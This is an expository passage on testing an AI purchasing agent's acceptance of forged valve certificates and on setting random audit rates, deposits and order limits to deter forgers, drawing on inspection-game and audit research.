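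Signatures therefore help an agent detect altered and impersonated documents, but not false statements from the real source. How much genuine data an agent rejects for lacking a signature depends on how many honest suppliers use them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 certificates are false, and that 10 of those carry valid signatures from a careless or dishonest laboratory. Of the 950 genuine certificates, suppose 250 are unsigned. An agent that accepts only signed certificates would accept 10 false ones and reject 250 genuine ones. If each false acceptance costs $10,000 and each false rejection costs $500, the average loss is $225 per certificate, compared with $500 for accepting everything. Most of the $225 comes from false rejections, so it would be better to check unsigned certificates than to reject them all.

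### Smoother curves and lower averages

A lower acceptance rate doesn't show that an agent's doubt has become more proportionate. If the step-like agent in the valve example began to reject competent forgeries as often as passable ones, its average acceptance would fall from 49 to about 26 percent. It would still jump from almost never accepting to almost always accepting, but at a forgery quality one level higher.

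The trial of Wan and colleagues' warnings used evidence from only one round of revision, so it leaves this possibility open. Comparing the warnings across several rounds would show whether they flattened the rise in belief or delayed it. Bronder's checking tool was tested on records that were either right or wrong, so that run gives no curve either. Nor does the 27.8 percent in the agent networks, which is an average over many claims.

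Other trials did measure a response at several levels. Aggarwal's trained model had a flat curve on the market questions, which was correct because no amount of evidence justified a forecast. In Zhang's trial, accuracy fell much more slowly with verification as the number of corrupted programs grew. But each program was either honest or corrupted, and the trial didn't vary how convincing a false finding was.

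On FLIPACT, the remedy that raised sensitivity, training on correct answers, also made the response steeper. In Gemma-3-12b, the fitted chance of a yes rose from 10 to 90 percent over 12.2 units of evidence score before training and over 2.8 units afterward. This was an improvement because the right response on FLIPACT is a step. An operator who judged remedies by the smoothness of the final decision would have rejected the most accurate version of the model.

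Feedback in the urn game produced the clearest gradual change, with trust rising as a participant's record grew. Under Laplace's rule, an unbroken run of true reports raises trust from 0.50 to 0.67, then 0.75, then 0.80, so each report adds less than the one before. This curve follows a source's past accuracy, and an agent could use it to decide how much to order from a supplier or how often to check. It wouldn't help with a supplier's first certificate, when there is no record yet.

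## Worked design: measuring the acceptance curve and setting the checks

This illustrative design, based on the earlier models and experiments, shows one way to test the valve-buying agent and decide how often to check the certificates it receives. Its data are invented.

### Building the test

The tester needs forgeries whose quality differs by known amounts. Suppose past audits have identified six flaws, such as a missing page number, and each appears independently on 40 percent of forged certificates and 20 percent of genuine ones. Finding a flaw halves the odds that a certificate is genuine, and not finding it raises them by a third. Correcting one flaw therefore multiplies the odds by 2.67. Forgeries with six flaws down to none give seven levels of quality, each 0.98 units of log-odds above the last.

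The tester then writes 100 purchase orders, each with its own supplier, valve and price. Every order appears once with a forgery at each level and once with a genuine certificate for the same valve. The genuine certificates have innocent flaws at the usual rate. That makes 800 sessions per model. Each session starts fresh, so the agent can't learn how many fakes the tester is using.

With 100 trials at a level, each using a different order, the standard error of the acceptance rate is at most 5 percentage points. It could reach 16 points if the tester ran ten orders ten times each, because an agent may give the same answer each time it sees an order. For this reason, Aggarwal calculated intervals by resampling whole cases, and Dong and colleagues resampled whole situations. The tester should still repeat ten of the orders 20 times at the levels where acceptance rises, to measure how noisy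 the agent's choices are.

The tester records four things in each session: how likely the agent thinks it is that the certificate is genuine, whether the agent accepts it, what checks it makes, and how many valves it orders. Asking for a probability might make the agent suspicious, so the tester can copy the session just before the decision and ask only the copy.

Small choices in the setup can change the result. In Aggarwal's pilot runs, telling models that 50 meant a coin flip, or offering "unknowable" as an option, suppressed the effect under study. Changing the program that read the answers so that it recognized a few more reply formats shifted some individual results by as much as 100 percentage points. The agent should also be tested in the mode it will use in deployment. When Dong and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3.5-27B, its threshold for acting fell from +2.7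 to +1.6, with little change in sensitivity.

The forgeries must differ from the genuine certificates only in ways the tester intended. Dong and colleagues checked for unintended clues by training a simple classifier on the wording of their questions, and it scored 0.498, where 0.5 is guessing. Aggarwal calculated the scores of strategies that ignore the question. Declining every question, the equivalent of rejecting every certificate, earned 50 points on a measure where the project had set 42 as the score to beat.

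### Fitting and reading the curves

For each model separately, the tester fits the logistic curve

P(accept) = l + (h − l)/(1 + e^(−a(x − τ)))

where x is the number of flaws corrected, l and h are the lowest and highest acceptance rates, a is the slope and τ is the midpoint. The rival is a step that jumps from l to h at a single point. A logistic curve with a very large slope is almost a step, so it can predict better only if acceptance takes intermediate values.

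The step and the logistic curve both need a floor and ceiling fitted to the data. Dong and colleagues fitted a separate rate on each side of their step but fixed their logistic curve to run from 0 to 100 percent. This may have favored the step, because 9 of their 21 models never reached a 50 percent rate of yes answers.

To compare the curves, the tester divides the orders into five groups, fits both curves to four of them, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. Each curve's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the agent did. Here are invented results for two agents, with 100 trials in each row.

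| Flaws corrected | Correct probability of being genuine | A's stated probability | A accepts | A calls the laboratory | B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 30% | 2 | 35 | 6 |
| 1 | 44% | 42% | 3 | 33 | 14 |
| 2 | 68% | 55% | 4 | 30 | 27 |
| 3 | 85% | 66% | 5 | 28 | 46 |
| 4 | 94% | 74% | 88 | 6 | 64 |
| 5 | 98% | 80% | 91 | 4 | 80 |
| 6 | 99% | 84% | 92 | 3 | 89 |
| Genuine certificate | 95% on average | 78% | 89 | 7 | 75 |

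The correct probabilities assume that 5 percent of certificates in the market are forged. Agent B never calls the laboratory.

For agent B, the logistic curve scores about 0.05 better per trial than the best step, so its response is graded. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, the median advantage was 0.010. For agent A, the two curves tie, so its response is step-like at this resolution. The tester could then add levels between the third and fourth corrections, for example by fixing only some of the missing page numbers, to see whether the rise is still sudden.

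Agent A's beliefs change gradually, but too little. Its stated log-odds rise by 2.5 between the crudest and the best forgery, when they should rise by 5.9. The problem is its choice to start accepting at a stated probability of 74 percent. With losses of $500 for a false rejection and $10,000 for a false acceptance, it should accept without a check only above 95.2 percent. At 74 percent, by its own estimate, accepting loses $2,600 on average and rejecting loses $370.

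Agent A also concentrates its calls at the wrong levels. If a $20 call always reveals the truth, it is worth making at every level in the table. But Agent A makes 126 of its 139 calls about forgeries at the first four levels, where it would have rejected nearly all the forgeries without calling. It almost stops calling at the level where it begins to accept them. It also orders the full 500 valves every time it accepts. An operator should therefore change when this agent calls and how much it orders, and needn't try to smooth its beliefs. Making the agent stricter wouldn't help against flawless forgeries, because it accepts them about as often as genuine certificates.

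The tester should fit each agent separately before averaging them. At the fourth correction, A's rate rises by 83 points and B's by 18, so the average rise of about 50 points describes neither agent.

### How often to check

The operator can also make forgery unprofitable by checking certificates at random. Suppose a forger gains G if the agent accepts a fake, loses F if a check exposes it, and spends c to make it. If the operator checks a share p of certificates and a check always catches a fake, the forger's expected profit is

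(1 − p)G − pF − c

This is negative when

p > (G − c)/(G + F)

The table gives the lowest check rate that deters a forger who spends $10 on each fake.

| Prize G | Nothing to lose | Loses $4,000 | Loses $4,000, but checks catch only half of fakes | Loses four times the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 90% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 18% |
| $1,000 | 99% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| $10,000 | 99.9% | 71% | impossible | 20% |

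Occasional random checks deter a forger only if getting caught carries a heavy penalty. A forger who loses only the fake will keep trying unless the operator checks almost everything.

Research on audits gives the same formula. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) studied people who may lie to obtain a benefit. The audit rate that leaves a liar with an expected gain of u is (payment − u)/penalty. If we set u to the cost of the fake and count the lost prize as part of the penalty, this becomes (G − c)/(G + F).

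They also give two real penalties that show why the last column of the table is constant. Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the amount of the toll plus up to $100, so larger tolls need more checking. China fines companies five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export, so checking 10 to 20 percent of deals is enough whatever their size. An operator could copy China's approach by asking suppliers for a deposit in proportion to the order.

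With a fixed penalty, the checking rate has to rise with the amount a forger could gain, much as people check a $100 note more carefully than a $5 one. If half of the orders are worth $100 to a forger and half are worth $1,000, the rates of 2.2 and 20 percent average 11 percent. Checking 11 percent of orders regardless of value would take the same number of calls but leave an expected profit of $440 on each large forgery. Das and colleagues show that everyone who lies will choose the false claim that pays best, so one weakly checked type of order is enough to attract every forger.

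These check rates can be lower once the acceptance curve is taken into account. If the agent would accept an unchecked fake with probability a, the forger gains aG from it on average, rather than G. For a $1,000 prize, fakes sent to agent A need a check rate of 1 percent if they contain three corrections and 18 percent if they contain four.

Random checking is hard to keep up for the same reason as random acceptance. Once forgeries fall to, say, one certificate in 1,000, accepting a certificate unchecked loses $10 on average. That is less than the $20 call, so an agent that decides case by case would stop calling. The operator should therefore have separate software choose random checks that the agent cannot skip.

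*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) supports this advice. It proves that publicly committing to a random inspection rate doesn't change the rate an inspector needs, but makes the other side obey for as long as inspections remain. Without the commitment, some violations continue. Once a fixed number of inspections runs out, the other side violates freely, so an operator should decide each check at random, independently of the others, instead of using up a monthly quota. *Audit Games* (2013), by Blocki, Christin and colleagues, also assumes that the adversary knows the audit policy, because security shouldn't depend on keeping the method secret.

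Commitment also changes the effect of penalties. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes George Tsebelis's argument that harsher penalties don't reduce crime, because inspectors respond by inspecting less. In the paper's own version of the game, the inspector collects the fine, and a larger fine does reduce violations. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014), fines deterred violations, but bonuses for compliance had a much weaker effect than the theory predicts.

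Purely random checking may miss the worst cases. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some factories through randomly assigned extra visits. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally inspected the factories it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year, but visited half of all factories less than once a year. Duflo and colleagues estimated that these targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. For the valve buyer, this suggests keeping the random rate as a minimum and adding checks wherever a certificate looks suspicious. The random checks are still needed because a forger who learned what arouses suspicion could avoid every targeted check.

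How to divide the effort depends on the kind of check. According to a result cited by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, an inspector should spread effort evenly when the first bit of effort catches the most violations, and otherwise concentrate it on a target chosen at random. A quick look at the laboratory's register is the first kind of check, so the agent could do it for every certificate. A pressure test reveals nothing until it is finished, so it is better to run it in full on a few randomly chosen orders.

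### Limiting what an unchecked certificate can win

The operator can also reduce G. Suppose a $10,000 order requires a check rate of 71 percent. If the agent first orders only $1,000 worth of valves and buys the rest after a successful check, a forger can gain at most $1,000 from an unchecked fake, so checking 20 percent of first orders is enough. Paying only after a sample valve passes a test would reduce G further.

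Rearranging the formula gives the largest safe exposure for a given check rate:

G ≤ (c + pF)/(1 − p)

If the operator can check 5 percent of orders, the limit is $221 when a caught forger loses $4,000 and about $11 when a caught forger loses nothing. The limit must apply to the total the agent has bought from a supplier without verification, or the forger will split one large order into many small ones.

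G is what the forger gains, which may be far less than what the factory loses. A valve that earns a forger $50 can cause $10,000 of damage. The deterrent rate is therefore a minimum, and an agent should also check a doubtful certificate when its own expected loss justifies the call. A saboteur who values the damage itself may have such a large G that only checking every certificate would deter them.

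### Choosing features by what they cost to fake

An operator can measure c in the formula by paying people to produce fakes. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, did something similar in Kenya with 1,557 people and a smartphone app that guessed characteristics such as income from their phone use. They paid participants to change particular habits and measured how much each one shifted. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, texts were easier than calls, and the average length of calls was easier than the variation in length.

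They then built a decision rule that gave less weight to habits that were easy to change, and offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, say, high earners. When people were told how the app classified them, standard methods performed 23 percent worse on average, but the new rule only about 8 percent worse. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the new rule gives up some accuracy on the original data.

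An operator could hire testers to fake each feature of a certificate and record the time and money they spend. The agent should give weight to a feature if it is expensive to fake and more common on genuine certificates than on forged ones. Suppose a tidy layout costs $1 to fake and a convincing trading history costs $600. If the agent requires the history, the check rate needed for a $1,000 prize falls from 20 to 8 percent. If new software cuts the cost of faking a history to $6, the rate has to go back to 20 percent.

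Such changes can happen fast. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, as Galdin and Silbert did, before and after the site launched an AI tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent, starting in the first month. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so an easier way of producing a signal reduced its value even for people who hadn't used it. Employers who had hired recently reacted more strongly than others.

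The operator should therefore repeat the faking exercise whenever a major new tool appears, and probably every month or so. The random checks also provide warning because they cover an unbiased sample of certificates, which shows what share is forged and whether a feature still separates the fakes from the rest. Targeted checks can't show this, since they find forgeries mainly where the operator already expects them.

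### When the checks go wrong

A check that catches a fake with probability λ raises the required rate to

(G − c)/(λ(G + F))

Kolokoltsov and colleagues give this formula without the cost of the fake. If the result exceeds 1, even checking every certificate won't deter forgery. With a $1,000 prize, that happens when checks catch fewer than about one fake in five if the penalty is $4,000, or fewer than about 99 in 100 if there is no penalty.

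Checks can also penalize honest suppliers. If a check wrongly rejects 5 percent of genuine certificates, a 20 percent check rate and a $4,000 penalty cost an honest supplier about $40 per order on average. Raising the penalty to $18,800 would allow a check rate of 5 percent and an average loss of about $47, but the losses would be rarer and larger, and a single one might ruin a supplier. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) examines a similar choice for auditors who vote on software add-ons for language models and pay a penalty when they disagree with the final verdict. A small penalty makes careless or bribed votes attractive, while a large one leads honest auditors to avoid difficult cases. In simulations with penalty settings from 0.25 to 4, only the range between 2 and 3 was reasonable.

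Telephoning the laboratory to check a result doesn't help if the laboratory is part of the fraud. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Audits often cost less than taking the measurements would have. In 29 percent of audits, the auditor falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just inside the limit, as we would expect from forgers facing a sharp threshold.

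In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random to half of them, paid the auditors from a central fund, and announced a 20 percent chance of a surprise second measurement. In the second year it also tied their pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the factories polluted less. The experiment tested these measures only together, so we can't tell whether a 20 percent check rate alone would have been enough. The regulator also reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. If that was common practice, it might help explain why the extra random inspections in the 2018 experiment achieved so little. The lesson for the valve buyer is to have some certificates checked by a second laboratory that the supplier neither chooses nor pays.

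Throwaway identities reduce F. A forger who can abandon one company name and register another loses only what the operator can take, such as a deposit. *TAO* (2025) uses deposits in a system for verifying AI computations. Anyone may challenge a result, and a coordinator audits some at random. If challenges and audits together examine 5 percent of results, they catch a cheat 4.995 percent of the time. At that rate, the forger in the valve example would need about $18,800 at stake to be deterred from a $1,000 fraud.

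A deposit also has to remain at risk long enough for fraud to be discovered. If the operator returns it on delivery and the fraud emerges two months later, the forger already has the money back. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) describes a design that keeps deposits open to penalties for a fixed period after a withdrawal request and audits more often as suspicion rises.

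These protections are hardest on honest newcomers, who may have neither $4,000 to deposit nor a record to lose. After the writing tool appeared on Freelancer.com, the correlation between workers' reputation scores and employers' replies rose by 22 percent, and Cui and colleagues warn that this may favor established workers. Even with a 99 percent check rate, the operator doesn't have to turn newcomers away, because a reliable $20 call for each one costs far less than the $500 lost by rejecting a genuine supplier. If the only reliable check costs more than that, the agent can begin with orders too small to be worth faking. It can then check less and order more as the supplier gains more to lose, keeping unchecked orders within the safe limit.
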